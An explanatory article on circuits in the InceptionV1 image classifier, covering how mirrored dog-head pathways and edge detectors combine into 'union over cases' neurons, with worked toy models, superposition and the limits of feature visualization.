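# Union over Cases and Superposition: Two Weight Patterns Found in InceptionV1

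## What does it mean to read a pattern from a network's weights?

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a program that scores a photograph against 1,000 categories, from "grocery store" to "Siberian husky". *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition. It is a neural network, so it learned from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Training on the ImageNet photographs adjusted nearly seven million numbers, called weights, until the scores fitted the photographs well.

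Anyone with a copy of the network can look up its weights, but finding out what they do together is harder because they come without labels. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI reported some progress in *Zoom In*. They studied single neurons and weights and found that they could read small algorithms from them. This report covers two of the patterns they described. In a union over cases, the network detects variants of one thing separately, such as dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and then feeds both into a neuron that responds to either. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping combinations of neurons. The team's example was a car detector whose output seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the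 team had misread the car example.

### Neurons and the weights between them

A layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of grids, each recording how strongly one detector responded at each position in the image. Engineers call each grid a channel. Researchers who study InceptionV1 usually call it a neuron, since the same detector runs at every position. For instance, neuron 4e:55 is channel 55 of the layer mixed4e.

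To get a neuron's value at one position, the network looks at a small window of the previous layer around that position. It multiplies every value in the window by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols, if $a_i$ is the grid of neuron $i$ in the previous layer, neuron $j$ in the next layer has the value

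$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v}W_{ij}(u,v)\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $(u,v)$ runs over the positions in the window.

The connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is therefore a small grid of numbers, $W_{ij}$, with one number for each relative position, so a 5x5 window gives 25 numbers. A positive number means that activity of the earlier neuron at that position excites the later one, and a negative number means that it inhibits it. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how to display these grids. The weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array, and choosing one neuron from each layer leaves a two-dimensional grid that can be shown as an image.

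The weights of curve detectors in layer mixed3b are the easiest to read. Each detector responds to a curve in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and draws on simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation as a grid, the strong positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. At every point along that curve, a short piece of curve running the same way increases the later neuron's activation. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points. In practice, reading an algorithm from the weights means using knowledge of what the two neurons detect to say in words what the grid computes.

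### InceptionV1's branches, and a ReLU left out

InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2. Nine modules follow: mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. The grids shrink from 28 by 28 positions in 3a to 7 by 7 in 5b, so later neurons respond to larger parts of the photograph. The number of neurons in a layer rises from 256 to 1,024 over the same modules.

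Inside each module, four branches process the same input in parallel, and the module stacks their outputs. In layer 4d, for example, the input is 512 neurons from 4c. The first branch applies a 1x1 convolution, which covers a single position, and produces 112 neurons. The second uses a 1x1 convolution to reduce the 512 inputs to 144, then applies a 3x3 convolution to produce 288 neurons. The third reduces the inputs to 32, then applies a 5x5 convolution to produce 64. The fourth takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood, then applies a 1x1 convolution to produce another 64. Szegedy and colleagues added the reduction step because a 5x5 convolution over hundreds of inputs takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) explains that compressing the inputs before combining them should lose little, because neighbouring activations in a vision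 network are highly correlated.

The bottleneck makes the weights harder to read, because a neuron in 4c connects to a neuron in the 5x5 branch of 4d only through 32 intermediate neurons. Olah's team multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single 5x5 grid for each pair of neurons. For that branch, this produces 819,200 numbers, about twelve times the 67,584 weights it actually contains (excluding biases). All of them are mixtures of the same 32 intermediate signals, so they form what mathematicians call a low-rank matrix. The 1x1 branch doesn't need this step, because a single weight already links each pair.

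Multiplying out the weights is inexact because every convolution in InceptionV1, including the bottleneck's, ends in a ReLU, and the multiplied-out weights leave the bottleneck's ReLU out, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two bottleneck neurons take inputs $p$ and $q$, one computing $\max(0,p-q)$ and the other $\max(0,q-p)$. A later neuron that adds the two together responds with $|p-q|$, which depends on both inputs. But the multiplied-out weight is $1-1=0$ from $p$ and $-1+1=0$ from $q$, so the diagram would show no connection.

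Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in the real network when they multiplied weights across a whole layer rather than just a bottleneck. Neuron 3b:345 detects the boundaries of objects, partly by responding to places where fine detail meets blur, whichever side the detail is on. A neuron for fine detail two layers back excites it through some intermediate neurons and inhibits it through others. Both effects are strong, but they cancel in the multiplied-out weights. The approximation is therefore worst when an input excites a neuron in one case and inhibits it in another, which can easily happen if the neuron accepts opposite cases. It can also make the opposite error, showing a connection through a bottleneck neuron that outputs zero for a given photograph.

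Voss and colleagues skip the bottlenecks partly because the neurons there often respond to several unrelated things. This makes the diagrams easier to read, but it also removes the part of the network where one would most expect features to share neurons. The diagrams also leave out most of each neuron's many small weights, because the team usually looked at the largest ones. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter.

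### Naming the neurons at both ends

We can interpret these grids of weights only after working out what the two connected neurons detect. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same work, Olah divides the task into two steps, neither of them easy: correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights that connect them.

The simplest way to name a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones the neuron responds to most strongly. These show what accompanies a strong response, which may not be what causes it. In the talk, Olah gives the example of neuron 4b:409, which responds most strongly to photographs of dog heads. But a snout detector with a wide field of view would pick out much the same photographs, and so would a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

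Feature visualization is meant to separate these possibilities. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes starting with random noise, calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's response, adjusting the image to raise the response, and repeating. Without further constraints, this mostly produces fine-grained noise that happens to excite the network. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. For 4b:409, the finished image had a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which favours "dog head" over "snout".

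A synthetic image shows one extreme example of what excites a neuron, and there may be others. Neuron 4a:143 at first seemed to detect the tops of dog heads, because its image had two eyes under downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture was a better description of what the neuron detects. Photographs supported this description, including one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture, which also excited the neuron.

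Suppose 4a:143 had a strong positive weight to a later neuron for bears. That weight would look like an odd mixture of dogs and bears if we called 4a:143 a "dog head" neuron, but it would be expected if we called it a "fur" neuron. The weight is the same either way, so the apparent mixture comes entirely from the label. The same can happen if the later neuron's name is too narrow. A dispute about names can therefore become a dispute about how networks store information, and Cammarata now holds that weak tools helped make InceptionV1's late layers look incoherent.

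In 2020, the names given to neurons were very good for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for these, including artificial drawings of curves at controlled angles, photographs rotated until one detector stopped firing and the next one started, and a version of the circuit with hand-set weights that closely mimicked the original. Several of these tests become laborious in later layers, where the team relied more on circuits. They checked whether a neuron was built from sensible parts and whether later neurons used it sensibly. These checks are useful, but they depend on the names given to the connected neurons, so one wrong name can make another seem right. Olah said in a talk that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with some 80% coverage in early vision. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and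 colleagues, 2020) counts 1,056 neurons in the early layers, conv2d0 to 3b. Together, these figures imply that the team understood roughly one in four of the neurons in the later layers, which include the dog and car circuits.

Later work has weakened the case for feature visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested the method on InceptionV1 itself. They used neurons in the final layer, where each neuron is known to stand for one category, and checked whether the synthetic image for a category activates the same earlier neurons as photographs of that category. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic image's activations matched those of the photographs about as poorly as activations from photographs of a different category did. The match improved only in the last third. They recommend using the method to explore rather than to confirm,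 and always alongside real photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, cites experiments in which feature visualizations gave people no better insight into a network's behaviour than photographs did.

The test by Geirhos and colleagues means that a striking synthetic image is weak evidence on its own. The test covered only the final layer's images, so it does not show that any particular middle-layer neuron is misnamed. Researchers are still working on better checks. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes treating a name as a hypothesis, building new inputs that contain the named thing, and measuring whether the neuron responds as expected.

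### Pure, multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

A pure neuron responds to only one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents. A multifaceted neuron responds to several distinct cases. The term comes from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), which gives the example of an output neuron for "grocery store" that has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Ordinary feature visualization tends to blend such cases into one muddled picture. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the relevant photographs into clusters, averaged a few from each, and started a separate optimisation from each average, which gave one clear picture per case. In the network they studied, a relative of the earlier classifier AlexNet, neurons in every layer had several facets, and those in higher layers had more.

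A polysemantic neuron is a multifaceted neuron whose cases appear unrelated. The standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that no shared shape explained this, because the synthetic images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. Such neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one grid of weights represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

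Whether a neuron is pure, multifaceted or polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single feature. A neuron for bell peppers is pure if "bell pepper" counts as one feature, and multifaceted if red, green and yellow peppers count as three. To call it polysemantic, one must also judge that the cases are unrelated, and that judgement doesn't come from the weights.

### Where the motifs come from

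Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims, which they labelled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case).
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

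"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares its three claims about neural networks to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, of which two lasted and one was badly wrong. The paper has only anecdotal evidence for its claim that similar features form in different models, chiefly that curve detectors and a few other simple features had turned up in several vision networks.

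The word "motif" is part of the claim about circuits. In systems biology, a motif is a small wiring pattern that recurs across large networks, such as gene regulation networks. The concept is useful because understanding a pattern once helps everywhere it occurs. Olah and colleagues named three motifs in neural networks. They found equivariance in the curve detectors, where the grid of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve. They found union over cases in the dog head circuit and superposition in the car circuit. They wrote that they had seen these motifs repeatedly, in InceptionV1 and in other models, though in the essay they work through only one circuit for each.

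## How does the network join left-facing and right-facing dog heads?

An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs and their parts. Olah and colleagues found a group of these neurons that processes dog heads facing left or right. A left-facing head has its snout on the left and its neck on the right, and a right-facing head has the reverse. The direction doesn't matter for naming the breed, so a neuron that responds to a dog head facing either way is useful.

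InceptionV1 builds such neurons by taking a union over cases. The name comes from set theory, because the photographs that excite the final neuron are roughly those that excite either the left-facing or the right-facing detectors.

### Two mirrored pathways

The circuit runs through four layers, from 3b to 4c. Olah and colleagues' diagram of it shows fourteen neurons: two in 3b, four in 4a, six in 4b and two in 4c. Over three layers the neurons form two pathways, and each detector in one has a mirrored counterpart in the other. For instance, the head detectors 4a:222 and 4a:308 feed a pair of "head with neck" neurons in the next layer, 4b:443 and 4b:429.

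The same two head detectors also feed 4b:418, which responds to heads facing either way. The network therefore starts to join the two cases before the pathways end, since other neurons in layer 4b still keep left and right separate.

Mirroring the photograph should make the two pathways swap roles. The left-facing detector should now respond as the right-facing one did before, at the mirrored position. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found the same equivariance here as in the curve detectors, with weights that flip instead of rotating. Take the grid of weights $W_{L}$ from a left-facing detector to the left-facing detector in the next layer, and the corresponding grid $W_{R}$ in the other pathway. If $u$ counts positions from left to right, the symmetry says that

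$$W_{R}(u,v)\approx W_{L}(-u,v)$$

so one grid is the mirror image of the other. Rotated copies of a feature, such as the curve detectors, are common in early layers. By the middle layers, they become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common. Besides dog snouts, the group found flipped pairs for S-shaped curves and for a human beside an animal. The change makes sense for photographs of animals, since a dog is about as likely to face left as right but is seldom upside down. They also warn that the copies may not be exact, because one neuron in a family can have slightly different wiring or a small exception.

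The two pathways also inhibit each other at every step. A left-facing detector excites the left-facing detector in the next layer and inhibits the right-facing one through negative weights, and the right-facing detector does the reverse. This sharpens the contrast between them. Suppose the evidence at some position is 0.7 for a left head and 0.5 for a right head, and that each detector excites its own successor with weight 1 and inhibits the other one with weight 0.4. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative and don't come from InceptionV1.) After one layer the values are 0.5 and 0.22. After two they are about 0.41 and 0.02, and after three the right-facing value is zero. Until one value reaches zero, each layer multiplies the difference between them by 1.4 and their sum by 0.6. A small difference in the initial evidence can therefore leave only one detector active within three layers,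 while equal evidence for both directions fades.

### Where the weights expect the head to be

Each connection is a grid of weights, so it also contains information about position. Olah and colleagues found that a head excites a "head with neck" neuron only if it is on the correct side of the neck. A head detector excites the left-facing neuron when it fires to the left of the neck, but not when it fires to the right. The neuron therefore responds to how the head and neck are arranged, not only to whether both are in the window.

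In the union step, the weights to 4b:418 from the left-facing and right-facing detectors also differ in spatial layout. The regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions, depending on which way the head faces, so the snouts of both kinds of head meet at one point. The two grids of positive weights could be the same if the unit only had to accept both directions.

A simplified case with positions along a single row shows how this works. Suppose a head detector responds most strongly at the middle of the head, and the tip of the snout is two positions further forward. A left-facing head with its snout at position 10 then excites the left-facing detector $L$ at position 12. A right-facing head with its snout at the same place excites the right-facing detector $R$ at position 8. Now let the union neuron compute

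$$U(x)=\max\big(0,\;L(x+2)+R(x-2)-b\big)$$

where $b$ is a threshold. For the left-facing head, $U$ is active at $x=10$, because $L(12)$ is large. For the right-facing head it is also active at $x=10$, because $R(8)$ is large. With identical weights centred on zero, the first head would have excited the union neuron at 12 and the second at 8, four positions apart for snouts in the same place.

A later neuron that takes $U$ as input can therefore use $U$'s position as the position of a snout, whichever way the dog is facing. The real weights cover a region instead of a single offset, which probably helps with heads of different sizes, since the snout is farther from the middle of a larger head.

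### Why the circuit resembles XOR

Olah and colleagues say the dog-head circuit has some XOR-like properties because its pathways inhibit each other. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true, while an ordinary "or" is also true when both are. A small model with one round of inhibition shows why inhibition produces these properties.

Let $l$ be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position, and $r$ the evidence for a right-facing head. The two oriented detectors and the union neuron compute

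$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-0.8r),\qquad R=\mathrm{ReLU}(r-0.8l),\qquad U=\mathrm{ReLU}(L+R-0.2)$$

For comparison, take a neuron that has no separate cases and simply adds up the evidence, $\mathrm{ReLU}(l+r-0.2)$.

| What is in the window | $l$ | $r$ | $L$ | $R$ | $U$ | Neuron without separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
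| Right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jumble of head parts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Full evidence for both | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The two designs give the same result for clean heads and for empty patches. They differ on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, whose parts give moderate support to both directions.

The neuron without separate cases responds more strongly to the jumble (1.0) than to a real head (0.8). In the circuit with separate cases, the two directions nearly cancel and the response to the jumble is only 0.04.

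The resemblance to XOR is only partial, because full evidence for both directions still gives an output of 0.2. With these weights, the inhibition would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.9 to reduce the output to zero.

The network needs separate detectors to respond to either head alone but not to both together. Before its ReLU, a single neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so its totals for "left only" and "right only" must add up to the same number as its totals for "neither" and "both". If each head alone gives 0.8, the other two totals must add up to 1.6. A neuron that output zero when both heads were present would then need a total of at least 1.6 on an empty patch, making it useless as a dog detector.

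The ReLUs on $L$ and $R$ matter just as much. Without them, $L+R$ would simplify to $0.2(l+r)$, which is 0.2 for the left-facing head and 0.24 for the jumble, so the jumble would score higher than the real head. Multiplying the weights together while ignoring the ReLUs would also hide the competition, leaving only a weak positive weight of $1-0.8=0.2$ from each input.

The network does the calculation separately at each position, and the inhibition acts only between detectors whose windows overlap, so two dogs facing each other from opposite edges of a photograph need not interfere with each other. A dog looking straight into the camera is a harder case. If a frontal view gives moderate evidence for both directions, the small model responds only weakly to it, much as it does to the jumble. Either the real network has another way to detect frontal heads, or its union neurons respond more strongly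 to profiles.

### How could training find such a circuit?

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn this. Gradient descent is the training procedure that repeatedly changes every weight by a small amount, in whichever direction reduces the error on the current photographs. It does not work toward a particular finished circuit. The network could also have learned a simpler solution, detecting the eyes, fur and snout together regardless of where they were. That detector needs only positive weights from each part, and each weight is useful as soon as it starts to grow. The circuit with two cases needs matching detectors over several layers, negative weights between them, and a later neuron that lines up their outputs, and some of these pieces do little until the others are in place.

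According to a footnote in the paper, parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left-facing and right-facing neurons. InceptionV1 may therefore use something like the simple solution alongside the sophisticated one.

The stronger the direct pathways are, the less the XOR-like behaviour matters. Suppose the union neuron in the small model also receives half of the total evidence directly, so that it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(L+R+0.5(l+r)-0.2)$. A left-facing head now gives 1.3 and the jumble gives 0.64. The neuron still responds more strongly to the real head, but by a factor of two instead of twenty. Olah and colleagues don't report how the two routes compare in InceptionV1. The direct route might also detect a dog facing the camera, though that is a guess.

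Later research makes it less surprising that training produces mirrored detectors. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues rendered 3D objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and recorded how each layer of AlexNet responded (*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, 2024). They measured how much each layer's responses differed between every pair of angles, then calculated an index that is high when a layer responds differently to different views of an object but similarly to mirrored views.

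The index stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers for animals, faces, chairs, aeroplanes and tools. It rose above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from every position in the image. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump. Three other convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, also developed the effect, but a vision transformer did not.

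Farzmahdi and colleagues then replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions. The index hardly changed, so the effect did not require that layer's learned weights. They argue that learning to tell symmetric objects apart encourages mirrored features in the convolutional layers. Pooling those features over a large enough area then gives the same result whether the object faces left or right.

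Dogs have left-right symmetry, so the same pressure could have produced the mirrored pathways in InceptionV1. This would explain the first half of the circuit better than the second, because averaging over positions discards the spatial detail that Olah and colleagues saw at the union step and doesn't require the pathways to inhibit each other. Farzmahdi and colleagues measured the activity of whole layers in other networks and did not trace weights between individual dog-head neurons, so their study is not a replication of the circuit.

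The dog-head weights most directly support invariance to mirroring, which is a narrower claim than invariance to pose, although Olah and colleagues call the final neurons "pose-invariant". A neuron can respond equally to left and right profiles and still respond differently to a frontal view. The face-processing system of macaque monkeys has neurons with each type of invariance. In area AL, neurons mostly treat mirrored views of a face alike but still distinguish a profile from a frontal view. In a later area, AM, neurons respond to a face's identity from any angle. The union neuron in the small model behaves like those in AL.

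### Has anyone tested the circuit?

Olah and colleagues had three kinds of evidence in March 2020. The synthetic image for the final dog-head neuron shows what the neuron responds to, although its geometry is impossible. The photographs that activate the neuron match this image and can be used to check for a second, unrelated kind of trigger. The weights show how earlier neurons could produce the response. The group also suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles, which could distinguish mirror invariance from full pose invariance, but reported no results.

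The weights are strong evidence that the two cases exist separately, because a grid that flips with the direction of the head would otherwise be an odd coincidence. They are weaker evidence of how much the circuit contributes to the network's output. The diagrams also omit the bottleneck ReLUs, which is a particular concern for 4b:418, since it responds to opposite cases.

A direct test would be to change the weights and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Olah and colleagues promised such a test in a future article analysing the circuit in depth, but that article never appeared. The December 2020 article on equivariance returns to the union step and shows the flipped weights, but doesn't change them.

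The closest thing to a published test is a single slide in Olah's talk, where he reports that removing the right-facing head-with-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the result expected from the circuit, and it suggests that the direct pathways could not fully make up for the loss. However, the slide doesn't include the method or the number of photographs. It also doesn't show whether left-facing animals were unaffected, a comparison needed to link the damage to direction. Removing one detector shows that the network uses it, but doesn't test the inhibition between the pathways or how the union neuron combines them.

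No other group seems to have published a replication of the dog-head circuit in another network. Anyone repeating the analysis in InceptionV1 would first have to settle a small discrepancy. The diagram of the whole circuit links to neuron 4a:325, while the close-up of the union step links to 4a:235. These could be two different neurons, or the same neuron with two digits swapped in one of the links.

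The curve detectors have had a much harder test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors' circuit by hand. According to Olah's talk, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. If the explanation had left out something essential, the rebuilt detectors should not have behaved like the originals. Nobody has done the same for dog heads, whose starting parts, such as snouts and fur, are already complicated features.

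Editing the weights would be easier than rebuilding the circuit. In the small model, setting the inhibition to zero leaves the response to a left-facing head at 0.8 but raises the response to the jumble from 0.04 to 1.0, so the same edit in InceptionV1 should make the union neurons respond more to scrambled heads while barely changing their response to clean profiles. Cutting the connection from the right-facing detectors to 4b:418 should mainly reduce its response to right-facing heads. Mirroring the grid that feeds a head-with-neck neuron should make it respond to a head on the wrong side.

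A further experiment would measure the direct pathways. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes how to remove most of the grids of weights in a network while preserving the response of a chosen feature. Applying this method to 4b:418 could show whether the left-facing and right-facing detectors remain after pruning or whether the direct connections are enough. There is more reason to test this now that Cammarata has withdrawn the team's reading of the car circuit, which came from the same essay and was also based on reading weights.

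## Where else does the network take a union over cases?

The same motif also appears in InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, where the features are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Edges with either side dark

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades toward its borders. It responds to an edge with a specific orientation, rough position and dark side. The Gabor filters in conv2d0 nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so that, for example, one responds to an edge that is dark on the left and the other to the same edge when it is dark on the right.

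Some neurons in conv2d1, which Olah's team called complex Gabor detectors, respond to an edge in their preferred orientation whichever side is dark. They still respond if the edge shifts slightly. Several Gabor filters of similar orientation excite each of these neurons, including both members of the reversed pairs. The team described this as an early example of union over cases.

Two pixels are enough to show the principle. Let $l$ and $r$ be the brightness of the left and right pixels, and let

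$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r),\qquad C=A+B$$

If the left pixel has brightness 0.2 and the right pixel has brightness 0.9, $A$ is 0.7 and $B$ is zero. Swapping the pixels swaps the values of $A$ and $B$, so $C$ is 0.7 in both cases. If both pixels have brightness 0.9, $C$ is zero, so $C$ responds to edges and ignores overall brightness. As with the dog heads, the union depends on the ReLUs, since without them $A+B$ would be zero for every image.

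This union is also easier to read from the weights than the one for dog heads. There is no bottleneck in front of conv2d1, and each of its neurons has just one weight from each neuron in conv2d0, so the positive weights from both filters are easy to see.

A neuron needs more than two filters to tolerate shifts. Suppose a filter's response to a striped pattern is $\cos\varphi$, where the phase $\varphi$ gives the position of the stripes within one cycle. The filter and its negative together give $|\cos\varphi|$, which falls to zero when the stripes move a quarter of a cycle from the peak response. A second pair, offset by a quarter cycle, brings the total to $|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$. This stays between 1 and about 1.41, so the neuron responds at every phase, though not equally. InceptionV1 also takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood between the two layers, which adds some tolerance.

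### Simple and complex cells

Neuroscientists had a similar account of the visual cortex long before InceptionV1. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (Lian, Almasi et al., 2021) traces it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who identified two types of neuron in the primary visual cortex of cats about 60 years earlier. Both types prefer one orientation. A simple cell responds when the light and dark parts of the image line up with the light and dark regions of its receptive field. A complex cell responds over a wide range of phases, meaning positions of the light and dark parts. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell pools simple cells that share an orientation and differ in phase.

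The classical mathematical model of a complex cell, the energy model, adds the squared outputs of two filters with different phases. If the filters are a quarter cycle apart, the total is $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$, so the response doesn't vary with phase. Equivalently, the complex cell has four simple cells as inputs, one for each sign of each filter. Apart from the squaring, this is the four-filter version of a complex Gabor neuron.

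The wiring in animals is less certain than the wiring in conv2d1. Some complex cells receive input directly from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, so they may not depend entirely on simple cells. The energy model also describes only some complex cells well. If complex cells do pool simple cells, something must determine which ones they pool. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar orientations, so pooling nearby cells might be enough. Mice and rats have complex cells without this arrangement, which led Lian and colleagues to favour selective pooling.

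They also criticise earlier models for using functions such as squaring, which treat positive and negative inputs alike, so the models ignore which side of an edge is dark without having to learn to. A ReLU lacks this symmetry, so InceptionV1 had to learn to join the reversed filters. In Lian and colleagues' model, complex cells learn from natural video, using simple-cell responses averaged over consecutive frames. A moving edge activates simple cells with different phases in turn, and the learning rule can connect cells that are active close together in time. InceptionV1 learned similar wiring from still photographs with category labels, so learning it doesn't require motion.

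Recent recordings give the pooling account some support. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in mice. For each neuron, they synthesised 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. Most of these images activated their neurons strongly when shown to the mice. Neurons ranged continuously from simple to complex behaviour, and only a small subset closely resembled classical complex cells. In a separate dataset that includes a map of the synapses, neurons were more invariant than the neurons that fed them. A hierarchy of unions would produce this pattern, but so could other circuits that build up invariance in steps.

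### How a union discards what a family keeps

In group theory, a function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output, so $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$ for every transformation $g$. Olah and colleagues apply this definition to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. At one position in the image, $f(x)$ is a list of ten responses, one per orientation. Rotating the image by one step moves each response one place along the list, so the list still contains the curve's orientation, at least approximately, since the real detectors are not perfectly spaced.

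A union adds up the list. If $U(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k f_k(x)-b)$ and the rotation $g$ moves every response one place, then

$$U(g\cdot x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k f_{k-1}(x)-b\Big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k f_k(x)-b\Big)=U(x)$$

where the last place on the list wraps round to the first. The terms change order but the sum stays the same, so $U$ is invariant and the orientation is lost. When each connection is a grid of weights, the grids have to rotate or flip to match the cases, as they do for dog heads.

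A union can also cover only part of a family. For example, eight edge detectors spaced 45 degrees apart can be joined in opposite pairs to make four neurons. Each neuron responds the same way to an edge and to that edge rotated by 180 degrees, but the four still distinguish four orientations. Complex Gabor neurons do this because the rotation only swaps the edge's dark and light sides, and they respond the same way to either arrangement.

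Whether adding up a family produces a union depends on the neuron's threshold. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in several orientations feeding a circle detector, with weights that rotate from one orientation to the next. Suppose eight curve detectors each contribute 1 when their piece of the circle is present. With a threshold of 0.5, any single curve activates the neuron, which makes it a union, but with a threshold of 6, the neuron needs most of a circle. The weights are identical in both cases, so the two can't be told apart in the usual diagrams, which leave out the bias that sets the threshold.

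This ambiguity disappears if the cases exclude each other. One head can't face both left and right, and one edge can't have both sides dark, so a neuron that needed both cases at once would hardly ever respond. Olah and colleagues present five circuits that turn equivariant features into invariant ones, but only the dog-head circuit is clearly a union. The other four produce circles, diverging lines or patterns with one colour at the centre and another around it, all of which need several inputs in the right places.

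### Boundaries, lines and colours

Texture boundaries provide a clearer example. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, as often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background. All fifteen draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture. The spatial arrangement of inputs from the two groups determines the direction each neuron prefers.

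In the next layer, the high-low frequency detectors feed 3b:345, the boundary detector that accepts fine detail on either side. Schubert and colleagues show that three other boundary detectors, 3b:376, 3b:368 and 3b:151, also accept fine detail on either side. When they grouped the high-low frequency detectors by orientation, ignoring which side had the fine detail, the weights within each group were similar. They also found that eight of the twenty mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the whole family help to detect boundaries.

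The separate cases are useful here for the same reason as in the two-pixel example. A neuron that added up fine detail on both sides would respond most strongly to a uniform patch of grass or fur. Each high-low frequency detector subtracts one side from the other, so uniform texture largely cancels out. The boundary detector can then respond to a difference of either sign.

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In other networks they also traced how earlier neurons produce the detectors, but they didn't examine whether later neurons join opposite pairs. So there is good evidence that the cases recur across networks, but much less evidence that later neurons take a union over them.

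Line detectors take a union over colour. In a circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, detectors for horizontal colour contrasts of every hue excite a horizontal line detector, and detectors for vertical contrasts inhibit it, so it responds to orientation regardless of hue. Advancing a contrast detector's hue by 180 degrees swaps its two colours, which has the same effect as turning the pattern upside down. A line detector that responds to every hue therefore also responds whichever side each colour is on.

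A union can act through negative weights too. One neuron in mixed3a detects black-and-white regions, and nearly all its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors. Any one colour is enough to suppress it, so it roughly computes "not (red or green or blue ...)".

Cammarata and colleagues traced curve detectors back to lines and edges. These detectors mostly keep their orientations separate from one layer to the next instead of taking a union over them. Detecting circles and spirals depends on which way each piece of curve bends, and joining the orientations early would lose that information. The possible exceptions are "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill gaps in the curve detector family.

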